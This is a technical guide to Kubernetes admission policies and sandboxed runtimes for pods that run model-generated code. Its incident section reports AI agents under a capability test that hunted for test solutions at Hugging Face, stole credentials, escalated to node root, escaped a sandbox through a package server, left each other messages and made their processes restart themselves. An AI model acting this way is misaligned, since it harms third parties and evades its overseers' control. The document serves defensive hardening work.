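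The Kubernetes project doesn't recommend a single security profile for sandboxed pods, because the protection they need depends on how the sandbox works. Each operator has to decide which RuntimeClasses count as sandboxes and which other rules to keep.

### A rule on `runtimeClassName`

This expression for a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy accepts a pod only if it names an approved class:

```
has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
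object.spec.runtimeClassName in ["gvisor", "kata"]
```

The first line rejects pods that omit the field, because they would normally run under runc. A rule that only banned classes known to use runc would miss them. Users can't change the field after a pod is created, so the policy only has to check new pods.

Pod authors can choose any class on the list, so the policy guarantees only as much isolation as the weakest class provides. If one namespace needs a different class for GPU work, the policy's binding can use a parameter object to give that namespace a different list.

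#### Rejecting a pod or filling in the class

A rejection tells the author what is missing, but every existing pod template needs the new field before it will work. A MutatingAdmissionPolicy can add the class instead:

```
Object{spec: Object.spec{runtimeClassName: "gvisor"}}
```

A match condition of `!has(object.spec.runtimeClassName)` limits the change to pods that don't specify a runtime class. After the change, Kubernetes runs its built-in mutating controllers again, so the RuntimeClass controller can add the class's scheduling rules and memory overhead. An operator can check the resulting pod with a server-side dry run.

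Automatically filling in a pod's RuntimeClass doesn't replace the validating rule, because the pod's author can still name a class that uses runc. Authors may also be unaware that their programs now run under gVisor, which makes compatibility problems harder to diagnose.

Some projects add the runtime class to the pod's configuration before anyone submits it. Agent Sandbox's gVisor example does this with kustomize, a tool that edits Kubernetes configuration files. Anyone who submits the original file gets an ordinary container.

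The validating rule is enough for the spreadsheet service, which creates every pod from one template. In a namespace where many people write pod specifications, adding the class automatically saves work, and the validating rule catches the remaining cases.

### What the rule depends on

The admission rule checks a name, so its protection depends on what that name selects on each node.

#### RuntimeClass objects

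The rule holds only if untrusted users can't delete and recreate RuntimeClasses. These objects don't belong to a namespace, so a RoleBinding can't grant that permission. Operators therefore only need to review ClusterRoleBindings to see who has it.

A second policy can fix the handler for each approved name. It has to match `runtimeclasses` in the `node.k8s.io` API group:

```
(object.metadata.name != "gvisor" || object.handler == "runsc") &&
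(object.metadata.name != "kata" || object.handler == "kata")
```

`runsc` is gVisor's runtime program and the usual name of its handler.

#### Handlers on the nodes

A RuntimeClass selects an existing handler and installs nothing on the node, as GoLinuxCloud's *Run Sandboxed Containers with RuntimeClass and gVisor* explains.

Admission can't check what a handler does, so operators should compare kernel versions in a test pod on each new node before running sandboxed work there. Repeating the test after every change to containerd's configuration catches later mistakes.

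#### Dedicated node pools

Running sandboxed pods on their own nodes limits what an attacker can reach after an escape. Agent Sandbox's sample policy requires a node selector and a toleration that direct each Sandbox to Google's gVisor nodes.

Separate rules have to keep other pods off those nodes. In other namespaces, a policy can reject any toleration for the pool's taint. It must also reject a toleration with the operator `Exists` and no key, because that matches every taint. A pod can bypass the scheduler by setting `nodeName`, and a `NoSchedule` taint doesn't stop it, so the policy should reject that field too. Network plugins and other node agents still need exceptions.

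### Each setting under gVisor and Kata Containers

The table describes common default configurations. "Contained" means the setting affects only the sandbox, and "passed through" means the setting still gives code access to something outside the sandbox.

| Setting | gVisor | Kata Containers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `privileged: true` | Full powers in the sandbox, without most node devices | Full powers in the virtual machine, possibly with node devices | Contained under gVisor; under Kata, depends on containerd |
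| Added capabilities | Apply to gVisor's own kernel | Apply to the guest kernel | Contained |
| Root user | Root in the sandbox and on mounted files | Root in the virtual machine and on mounted files | Contained, except for mounted files |
| `hostPID`, `hostIPC` | The sandbox's own processes and shared memory | The virtual machine's own processes and shared memory | Contained |
| `hostNetwork` | Normally no working connection | Can disrupt the node's network | Unsupported |
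| `hostPort` | Opens a port on the node | Opens a port on the node | Passed through |
| `hostPath` | Node files appear in the sandbox | Node files appear in the virtual machine | Passed through |
| Token and Secret volumes | Code can read them | Code can read them | Passed through |
| Outgoing connections | Same reach as an ordinary pod | Same reach as an ordinary pod | Passed through |
| No memory limit | The pod can exhaust the node's memory | The virtual machine keeps its default size, often 2 GiB | Contained only under Kata |

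#### Privileged mode

containerd normally gives a privileged container the node's devices, and Kata can attach them to the virtual machine. If one of them is the node's disk, code in the virtual machine may be able to read the node's data without attacking either kernel. An administrator can prevent this by setting `privileged_without_host_devices = true` in Kata's section of the containerd configuration. The API server can't tell whether a node has this setting, so the admission rule against privileged containers is still necessary.

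gVisor has no drivers for most of the node's devices. A privileged container there mainly gains full capabilities inside the sandbox.

#### Capabilities and root

`SYS_MODULE` has no effect in gVisor because its kernel can't load modules. `SYS_TIME` can't change the node's clock from either sandbox. gVisor also removes `NET_RAW` unless an administrator starts it with `--net-raw`.

Code can still use its capabilities to harm other containers in the same pod. With `NET_ADMIN`, for example, it may be able to delete a helper container's firewall rules.

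A process that runs as root in the sandbox usually has root access to files on mounted volumes too. This matters if several pods share a volume and rely on file permissions to protect some of its contents.

#### The node's network and files

gVisor has its own network stack, which normally can't use the node's network. If an administrator starts gVisor with `--network=host`, however, it passes network calls to the host kernel, and a pod with `hostNetwork` can then use the node's network. Under Kata, `hostNetwork` can cause the runtime to reconfigure the node's own network interfaces, so the ban also protects the node from accidental damage.

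gVisor and Kata both pass `hostPath` files through, so code can still read any credentials in a mounted `/var/lib/kubelet`. By default, gVisor doesn't let programs connect to sockets in mounted host directories, and under Kata such connections normally fail because the socket belongs to the host kernel. Mounting containerd's socket is therefore less dangerous than in an ordinary pod.

#### Seccomp

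Restricted requires a seccomp profile, but the profile may have no effect in a sandboxed pod. gVisor ignores it by default, and Kata's usual configuration doesn't apply it inside the virtual machine. gVisor and some virtual machine monitors apply seccomp filters to themselves, but those filters don't come from the pod specification.

### How much a sandbox justifies looser rules

According to Kubernetes, privileged permissions need less restriction when a workload is isolated from the underlying kernel, so workloads that need extra permissions can still run in isolation. Docker's sandboxes for developers' own machines use a similar approach. Docker's *Security model* states that an agent has full control of its microVM, including `sudo`, while the virtual machine prevents it from accessing anything on the host that the user hasn't shared.

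Agent Sandbox's sample policy is stricter. It requires gVisor and also makes every container drop all capabilities and run as a non-root user. The project calls this defence in depth, which means keeping several barriers in case one fails. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists the same requirements, and Google's Kubernetes service enforces them with an admission policy.

The table supports the Kubernetes position for capabilities, root and the node's process list. The same argument doesn't apply to `hostPath`, host ports or tokens, because these let code reach things outside the sandbox without escaping it. It also doesn't justify allowing privileged mode under Kata unless every node withholds its devices from the pod.

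Restricting privileges is still useful inside a sandbox. In Kata, a process with root and full capabilities can often access the virtual devices directly, while a process running as an ordinary user first has to exploit the guest kernel. Running the code as an ordinary user therefore puts another barrier between it and the virtual machine monitor. The difference is smaller in gVisor, where even root can't run its own code inside the Sentry, but extra capabilities still expose more of the Sentry's code to attack.

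Restricted settings also protect the node when the sandbox is missing. If a node's `kata` handler points to runc by mistake, a Restricted pod still runs as an ordinary hardened container, whereas a pod with root and extra capabilities poses a serious risk. The seccomp rule is worth keeping for this case because runc applies the profile.

These protections cause almost no problems for a code interpreter, so its pods should meet the Restricted standard and also run in a sandbox. An exception is easier to justify for a coding agent that needs `apt`. The agent's operator can allow root and the five capabilities that package managers typically need, while keeping every other rule. An agent that builds container images may need more capabilities, and granting them is much safer in a sandboxed pod than in an ordinary one.

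A cluster that also requires user namespaces may need to exempt sandboxed pods whose runtime doesn't support them, so operators should test the two together before enforcing both rules.

### The risk of exempting a RuntimeClass

Pod Security Admission can exempt every pod that uses a particular RuntimeClass. The setting is short:

```yaml
exemptions:
  runtimeClasses: ["gvisor"]
```

An administrator might exempt the `gvisor` runtime class from Pod Security Admission so that coding agents can run as root under gVisor. But the exemption turns off all Baseline and Restricted rules for these pods, including those on settings that gVisor passes through. A pod that uses `gvisor` could run as root and mount the node's whole file system with `hostPath`. Pod Security Admission would accept it without a warning, and code in the pod could then read or change the node's files without escaping the sandbox.

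The exemption applies in every namespace, so anyone who can create pods in a Restricted namespace can avoid its rules by adding one line to the specification. If a node's handler points to runc, the same line gives them an ordinary container with no Pod Security restrictions.

The exemption is especially dangerous when combined with a policy that fills in the runtime class. Pod Security Admission checks pods after mutation, so if the policy adds `gvisor` to every pod in a namespace, all of them become exempt.

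It is safer to leave the exemption list empty and give agents that need extra privileges their own namespace with custom rules. If a cluster already has an exemption, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can still ban the dangerous settings in exempt pods. Administrators can find these pods in the audit log, where Kubernetes adds the annotation `pod-security.kubernetes.io/exempt` with the value `runtimeClass`.

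### Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox manages long-running pods for agents, code interpreters and similar workloads. Its *Overview* describes it as an orchestrator, meaning it creates and manages pods but relies on a runtime such as gVisor or Kata to isolate them. The project supported both runtimes from launch, though Kaiser (2025), in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*, described the Kata documentation at that time as limited.

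The software adds four types of object to the Kubernetes API:

| Object | Purpose | Who should create it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable name and optional storage | The controller or a trusted operator |
| SandboxTemplate | A reusable pod specification with network rules | An administrator |
| SandboxWarmPool | A set of Sandboxes started in advance | An administrator |
| SandboxClaim | A request for one Sandbox | The service that runs the code |

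The last column follows the division in Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart*, where administrators own the templates and users create claims.

Suppose the spreadsheet service keeps ten Python environments ready. An administrator puts the image, security settings and RuntimeClass in a template and creates a warm pool of ten. When a customer asks a question, the service creates a claim, and the controller assigns it a waiting Sandbox and starts another to refill the pool. According to the Kubernetes project, starting a new pod usually adds about a second of delay, while Red Hat says a claim takes milliseconds.

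Agent Sandbox's installation instructions use version 1.0.2, and its API is at `v1beta1`. According to the release notes, claims have referenced a warm pool instead of a template since version 0.5.0. Guides that put a template reference in the claim, including Google Cloud's, use the older API.

#### Security defaults

Installing Agent Sandbox doesn't put pods in a sandboxed runtime. The starter example in the project's overview doesn't set a RuntimeClass, so its pod uses the node's default runtime. The quickstart's hardened template, with gVisor and tight network rules, is in a separate file. Red Hat warns that Agent Sandbox alone isn't a hardened security boundary and recommends Kata for any workload that might run model-generated code.

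Red Hat illustrates this with a demonstration in which prompt injection leads a model to write harmful code. The code escapes the container in an ordinary pod and reaches cluster secrets, but with Kata it stays in the virtual machine. Red Hat doesn't give the pod's security settings, so we can't tell whether Restricted would also have stopped the escape. Red Hat also overstates the protection when it says the virtual machine prevents access to cluster secrets, because Kata passes any token or Secret mounted in the pod into the virtual machine.

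The network defaults are stricter. The default policy blocks the metadata server and private addresses, but not the public internet. All Sandboxes from a template share this policy, so one change updates them all. An administrator can turn it off by setting `networkPolicyManagement` to `Unmanaged`, according to Agent Sandbox. The policy may not cover a Sandbox created without a template.

Version 0.5.0 fixed several weaknesses in the controller. Users can no longer override the system's reserved pod labels. Overriding them could have let users redirect another Sandbox's traffic. The controller now also requires an explicit label before it takes over an existing pod, service or storage claim that has no owner.

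#### Where admission applies

When the spreadsheet service creates a claim, the API server has no pod to check yet. Admission can check the pod's settings at several later points.

Agent Sandbox's sample policy checks the Sandbox object. If someone creates a Sandbox directly without gVisor, the API server returns an error to that person. If the Sandbox comes from a claim, the controller receives the error and logs it. The API server has already accepted the claim by then, so the service should set a deadline and treat any claim still unfulfilled at that point as a failure.

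The controller then sends the API server a request to create the pod. Pod Security Admission and any policies that match pods run on this request, as they do for pods from a Job. These checks matter most because they also cover pods that don't come from Agent Sandbox. As with Deployments, administrators shouldn't exempt the controller's service account from them.

The sample policy and Restricted have different requirements. The project's example of a compliant Sandbox doesn't set `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` or a seccomp profile, and neither does the template in Google Cloud's guide. In a Restricted namespace, the API server would accept either object under the sample policy's rules and later reject its pod. An administrator has to add both settings to the template.

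Pods in a warm pool pass admission when the controller fills the pool, possibly hours before a customer uses them. Claiming a pod doesn't trigger a new check of its security settings. After tightening a policy, an administrator should update the template and replace the waiting Sandboxes, or the next customers may get pods that meet only the old rules.

Suspending a Sandbox can have the opposite effect. The controller removes the pod while the agent is idle and creates a new one when the agent resumes, so the new pod has to meet the current rules. If an administrator tightened a policy in the meantime, the agent may fail to resume until someone corrects its specification.

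## What incidents and security advisories show

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The dataset caused code to run in a Kubernetes cluster, and the intruder went on to control nodes, so the case directly tests the rules on privilege, host access and credentials. Flaws in runc, NVIDIA's container software and the sandboxed runtimes also test these rules by showing what happens when the software that enforces a setting is faulty.

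### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used a dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's processing software and run code on a worker. The intruder then gained access to the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with public models, datasets or published packages. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced credentials and introduced stricter admission controls.

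OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an intrusion into Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 workers. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker pod to administrative and host-level access in several clusters.

No pod setting would have stopped the first step, because the worker's job was to open datasets that strangers had uploaded. Only a fix to the processing software could have prevented that step.

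#### Credentials within the worker's reach

Before the agents ran any code on a worker, they got one to return its environment variables, which contained production credentials. A rule against Secrets in environment variables would have kept the credentials out of that output. But the rule might not have protected them for long, because the same weakness exposed other local files, possibly including a mounted Secret. Keeping the credentials in a proxy outside the pod would have been safer.

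Code on the workers also obtained the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, but a network rule can block access to that service. One agent used the credentials to identify itself as the node and could then read that node and its pod. OpenAI reports that the agent's attempts to list more of the cluster or read Secrets failed; authorization stopped them.

An agent did more damage with a worker's service-account token. It used the token to read the credential of a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and could then reach other clusters. Withholding the token from the pod, or denying the service account permission to read Secrets, would have blocked this route.

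Running the workers under gVisor or Kata Containers would probably have changed little. Both pass environment variables and tokens through to the code, and neither blocks the metadata address. According to the published accounts, the agents reached Hugging Face's nodes through credentials and existing permissions, without exploiting the kernel.

#### How the agents reached the node

Accounts differ on how the agents became root on a production node. OpenAI reports that an agent entered a privileged workload that was already running. An admission rule added that day would not have affected that workload, because admission doesn't check running pods. Fewer privileged pods on the worker's node would have given the agent fewer targets.

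Two later analyses say the agent created a new pod instead. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* says the agent used a storage driver's right to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and that nothing in admission stopped it from creating a privileged pod with the node's files mounted. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* also says that no admission policy rejected privileged or hostPath pods. Both draw on Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

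Both accounts may be accurate, since many agents were working at once on different workers. OpenAI also confirms that the agents created a running privileged pod, with host networking and access to the host's processes and file system, in a separate cluster connected to Hugging Face's. Its report doesn't specify which admission policies that cluster had. Hugging Face later decided to tighten admission, which fits the analysts' claim but doesn't prove it.

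The Baseline standard forbids every one of those settings, so the API server would have rejected the pod if the namespace had enforced it.

### Why the ban must cover every namespace

Applying strict rules only where untrusted code runs, and leaving other namespaces at the Privileged default, would not have helped in the incident the analysts describe. The storage driver's permission covered the whole cluster, so an attacker with its token could create a pod in whichever namespace had the weakest rules.

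The ban on privileged and hostPath pods therefore has to cover every namespace where a stolen credential could create a pod. In practice this means the whole cluster, because an operator can't predict which credential an attacker will steal. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy whose binding selects all namespaces also covers new ones that nobody has labelled yet.

Node agents still need exceptions, which are the obvious target for an attacker. An exception for a whole namespace would let an attacker use a stolen token to create a privileged pod there. A narrower exception can also check which account sent the request. Kubernetes normally runs node agents through a DaemonSet, an object that keeps one copy of a pod on each node, and a controller creates the pods under its own account. If a policy accepts privileged pods only from that controller, an attacker with a storage driver's token can't create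 one directly. The driver's account must also have no permission to create or change DaemonSets, or the attacker could use one to make the controller create the pod.

Removing the unnecessary permission is just as important. Hatagale recommends never letting a storage driver create pods across the cluster. That restriction would have stopped the attacker from using the token this way and from starting ordinary pods that carry other accounts' credentials.

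Since v1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited the audiences for which a kubelet may request tokens, but this would probably not have helped here. trackr.live points out that nearly every pod has a token for the API server, so that audience was almost certainly already permitted on the node. A storage driver usually runs on every node, so its service account is within reach of anyone who controls a node.

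The ban on privileged pods also has to be in place in every connected cluster. The privileged pod that OpenAI describes ran in a sandbox cluster. Operators often configure such clusters loosely because they hold nothing valuable, but a shared access tool can give an attacker a path from them to other clusters.

#### What a ban would not have stopped

The analysts report that one stolen credential gave the agent full administrator rights on two clusters. An administrator can delete a policy or change its binding, so the ban would have helped only until the agent gained those rights. Loading policies from files on the API server can make them harder to delete or change.

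Hatagale expects that a ban would have blocked this step and left the agent with fewer privileges. The agent would probably have kept trying. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log, and a program that can make thousands of attempts is likely to find a namespace where an operator forgot to apply the ban. The agent would also have kept any permission it had to read Secrets.

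Rejected requests for privileged pods are easy to recognize, and storage drivers rarely create such pods in normal operation, so an alert on these rejections could have revealed the intrusion before the agent controlled a node. The alert would also have had to reach someone. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's detection system connected the signs of the attack but didn't page the on-call staff. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes.

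Prevention also takes much less work than cleanup. According to trackr.live, the agent spread to eleven nodes and set up its processes to restart themselves, so deleting its pods would not have removed it. Hugging Face had to rebuild the nodes.

### OpenAI's plan for confined execution

OpenAI's sandbox failed at an internal package server that its workloads were allowed to use over the network. The server had an unknown flaw, and no pod setting controls what such a service does.

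The company's plan to prevent a repeat has three parts:

- High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach.

During its initial response, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from those workloads. The microVM requirement corresponds to an admission rule on `runtimeClassName`.

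The incident shows why two network layers are useful. One agent became root in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it until it exploited the package server. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy normally depends on software on the node, so an attacker who controls the node may be able to remove the policy, but a firewall outside the node would still apply.

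The third part qualifies the usual advice to give coding agents an internal package mirror. A mirror that fetches whatever a client requests can become a route to the internet. OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on the package server, using credentials the company had given them to download packages. A mirror should therefore refuse uploads from sandboxes and be unable to connect to outside servers. It also needs the same isolation as the code that uses it, because that code can attack it.

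On 19 July, agents at OpenAI that had got into a package-server container used a published Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to become root on its node. They then gained administrator rights in that Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged pod with a host mount. Running the package server under a second kernel would have put another barrier between the agents and the node, and a prompt kernel update would have removed the flaw. A ban on privileged pods might not have stopped the agents, because by then they had the rights to delete it.

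The plan is OpenAI's own description of work that was still under way, so it isn't evidence that the new design works. Its assumption that any single workload, service or node may be compromised is sound, because all three were compromised in the incident.

### Flaws in runc

In November 2025, runc's maintainers published three advisories, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, and rated all of them high severity. CVE-2025-52565 affected versions from 1.0.0-rc3 onwards, and the other two affected all known versions. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain the fixes.

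All three flaws were in how runc prepares a container's files and kernel settings. An attacker who could interfere with that preparation might leave sensitive files in `/proc` writable or redirect runc's writes to it, and then take control of the node. A pod with `procMount: Default` would have passed admission and still lacked the protection that the setting normally provides.

The maintainers recommended user namespaces, which give the container no root access to the dangerous files. For other containers, they recommended a non-root user together with `no_new_privs`, both of which the Restricted standard already requires. This is good evidence for keeping the two rules, since they limited three flaws that nobody knew about when the Kubernetes project wrote the standard.

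AppArmor and SELinux were less dependable. The usual AppArmor profile blocks many writes to `/proc`, but CVE-2025-52881 could keep runc from applying it properly.

The maintainers also advised against running untrusted images. A code interpreter with a fixed image gives an attacker little control over how runc starts the container. A service that builds images from an agent's files needs runtime updates first, because the build instructions can influence the containers that run during the build and so give an attacker much more control.

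gVisor and Kata Containers don't use runc to start sandboxed pods on the node, so these flaws did not give code in those pods a direct route to the host. The same node may still use runc for its system pods and needs the update anyway.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a node's GPU and driver files available inside containers. Part of it runs with root privileges on the node while a container starts. NVIDIA published these three serious flaws in 2024 and 2025:

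| Flaw | Published | Severity score | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

The first two vulnerabilities could give a malicious image access to the host's file system. NVIDIA issued the second advisory because its fix for the first was incomplete, so operators who had updated promptly in 2024 had to update again. The third vulnerability could let an attacker run code with the toolkit's elevated privileges. For operators who couldn't update immediately, NVIDIA explained how to turn off the vulnerable startup step.

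A Restricted pod was little better protected against CVE-2025-23266 than other pods, because the faulty code ran outside the container, where the pod's security context doesn't apply. Running as a non-root user helped more against the first two flaws, because file permissions still applied to the exposed host files.

Two other admission rules help more. One accepts only approved images, which removes the easiest way to exploit these flaws. The other refuses GPU requests in namespaces that don't need them, and the operator can also keep pods from those namespaces off GPU nodes.

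A sandboxed runtime helps protect the host from flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit only if the toolkit runs inside the sandbox. Kata can keep NVIDIA's software inside the virtual machine when it uses GPU passthrough. Some gVisor installations run the toolkit on the host to prepare the container, so the sandbox does not protect the host from the toolkit's flaws.

### Flaws in sandboxed runtimes

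gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker have had flaws too, though the following three did not by themselves let code in a sandbox take over its host.

CVE-2025-2713, a gVisor vulnerability published in March 2025, let unprivileged users open restricted files because a process ran with root-like permissions until it first created another process. Setting `runAsNonRoot: true` therefore gave less protection than it appeared to. The risk was greatest where several customers shared a volume. A patched gVisor release fixes the flaw.

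CVE-2026-24834 affected Kata Containers installations that used Cloud Hypervisor before version 3.27.0. Code in a container could alter the guest's file system and become root in the virtual machine. The maintainers believed that the host and other virtual machines were safe, as a second kernel is meant to ensure. The case also supports keeping the Restricted profile for sandboxed pods, because it normally makes the guest's disk harder to write to.

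CVE-2026-1386, published in January 2026, is a medium-severity flaw in the jailer, the program that confines Firecracker on the host. It affects versions up to 1.13.1 and version 1.14.0, and is fixed in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. A host user who could write to the jailer's directories could make it overwrite other host files. Code inside a microVM normally has no such access, but a careless hostPath mount in another pod could provide it. The maintainers recommended updating, or restricting those directories to trusted users.

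AI agents can now search for such weaknesses themselves. In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark in which language models found and exploited deliberate misconfigurations in containers. In September, InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reported tests in which agents repeatedly escaped from virtual machines through kernel flaws, though Firecracker provided some containment.

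### Cases against controls

Each cell in the table shows the effect of one control on its own. "Prevented" means the control would have stopped the step, "limited" means it would have made the step harder or less damaging, and "unaffected" means it would have made little difference. The ban in the first column covers every namespace, and the other controls apply to the pod that ran the untrusted code or that the attacker exploited.

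| Case | Ban on privileged and hostPath pods | Non-root user, no privilege gains | Approved images only | No credentials, default-deny egress | Sandboxed runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: dataset runs code on a worker | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Hugging Face: worker and node credentials stolen | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected |
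| Hugging Face: agent enters a running privileged pod | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected |
| Hugging Face: agent creates a privileged pod | Prevented, unless the agent is already an administrator | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected |
| OpenAI: permitted package server opens the internet | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| OpenAI: kernel flaw gives root on a node | Unaffected | Unclear | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited |
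| runc, November 2025 | Unaffected | Limited | Limited | Unaffected | Prevented |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected | Limited if the toolkit runs in the sandbox |
| Kata Containers, CVE-2026-24834 | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited to the virtual machine |
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-1386 | Limited | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

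## A complete policy for pods that run model-generated code

This configuration is for a namespace called `generated-code`, where the spreadsheet service starts one pod per script. Pod Security Admission enforces the Restricted level there, and a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy checks the settings that Restricted does not cover. The cluster also needs a RuntimeClass named `gvisor` and a default-deny egress policy for the namespace, and the namespace's default service account must have no extra permissions.

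### The namespace

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: generated-code
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.37
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit-version: latest
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn-version: latest
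```

The `enforce` labels pin Restricted to v1.37, and the other four report violations of the newest rules.

The pin should match the cluster's minor version, so it doesn't need to change between patch releases. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 22, 2026* (2026) lists 1.37.3, 1.36.7 and 1.35.11 as available patch releases.

### The policy

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
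kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: generated-code-pods
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers", "pods/resize"]
  variables:
  - name: mainAndInit
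    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      (has(object.spec.initContainers) ?
        object.spec.initContainers : [])
  - name: allContainers
    expression: >-
      variables.mainAndInit +
      (has(object.spec.ephemeralContainers) ?
        object.spec.ephemeralContainers : [])
  - name: hasLimits
    expression: >-
      variables.mainAndInit.all(c,
        has(c.resources) && has(c.resources.limits) &&
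        ['memory', 'ephemeral-storage'].all(r,
          r in c.resources.limits &&
          quantity(c.resources.limits[r]).sign() == 1))
  validations:
  - message: "runtime: set runtimeClassName to gvisor"
    expression: >-
      has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'
  - message: "token: set automountServiceAccountToken to false"
    expression: >-
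      has(object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken) &&
      !object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken
  - message: "volumes: use configMap, or emptyDir with a sizeLimit up to 1Gi"
    expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
        has(v.configMap) ||
        (has(v.emptyDir) && has(v.emptyDir.sizeLimit) &&
          quantity(v.emptyDir.sizeLimit).sign() == 1 &&
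          quantity(v.emptyDir.sizeLimit)
            .compareTo(quantity('1Gi')) <= 0))
  - message: "files: set readOnlyRootFilesystem to true in every container"
    expression: >-
      variables.allContainers.all(c,
        has(c.securityContext) &&
        has(c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem) &&
        c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem)
  - message: "user: set runAsNonRoot to true for the whole pod"
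    expression: >-
      has(object.spec.securityContext) &&
      has(object.spec.securityContext.runAsNonRoot) &&
      object.spec.securityContext.runAsNonRoot &&
      variables.allContainers.all(c,
        !has(c.securityContext) ||
        !has(c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot) ||
        c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot)
  - message: "environment: use literal values only"
    expression: >-
      variables.allContainers.all(c,
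        !has(c.envFrom) &&
        (!has(c.env) || c.env.all(e, !has(e.valueFrom))))
  - message: "limits: set memory and ephemeral-storage limits above zero"
    expression: "variables.hasLimits"
  - message: "totals: stay within 1Gi of memory and 2Gi of storage"
    expression: >-
      !variables.hasLimits ||
      (variables.mainAndInit.map(c,
        quantity(c.resources.limits['memory']).asInteger()).sum()
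        <= quantity('1Gi').asInteger() &&
      variables.mainAndInit.map(c,
        quantity(c.resources.limits['ephemeral-storage'])
          .asInteger()).sum()
        <= quantity('2Gi').asInteger())
```

#### Which requests it checks

With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server rejects the request if it can't evaluate an expression. The two resource rules cover new pods, added debugging containers and changes to memory limits.

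The policy leaves out ordinary updates to `pods` because they can't change any field it checks. Including them would also block the Job controller from removing a marker called a finalizer from finished pods that predate a new rule and break it. Those pods would then stay in the API after someone tried to delete them.

#### The container lists

`mainAndInit` joins the main and init containers, and `allContainers` adds the debugging containers. Each `has()` test supplies an empty list if the pod has no containers of that type. The limit rules use `mainAndInit` because Kubernetes doesn't allow resource limits on debugging containers.

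According to the Kubernetes documentation, joining two lists keyed by name can overwrite an entry in the first with an entry of the same name from the second. This can't keep a container from being checked by the policy, because Kubernetes requires every container name in a pod to be unique.

#### The rules

| Rule | If the field is missing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | Rejects | Keeps the pod off the node's default runtime |
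| `token` | Rejects | Turns off the automatic API credential |
| `volumes` | Accepts a pod with no volumes | Blocks credentials and unlimited scratch space |
| `files` | Rejects | Protects the container's programs from changes |
| `user` | Rejects if missing for the pod | Restores a check that `hostUsers: false` turns off |
| `environment` | Accepts | Keeps Secrets out of environment variables |
| `limits` | Rejects | Protects the node's memory and disk |
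| `totals` | Leaves the decision to `limits` | Prevents an author from adding containers to exceed the cap |

The `volumes` rule lists allowed types so that it also blocks new kinds of credential. A rule that banned only service-account tokens would have missed pod certificates, which became stable only in v1.37, according to Kubernetes. If the service delivers large input files on storage claims, the operator can add `persistentVolumeClaim` to the list, as long as only administrators control the underlying volumes.

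The `sign()` tests reject a limit of zero, which Kubernetes treats as no limit. A rule that only sets a maximum, like the earlier, shorter `emptyDir` expression, accepts `sizeLimit: "0"`.

The `totals` rule converts each limit to bytes and adds them up. It doesn't limit how many pods the service can start, so the namespace also needs a ResourceQuota, a Kubernetes object that caps a namespace's total resource use.

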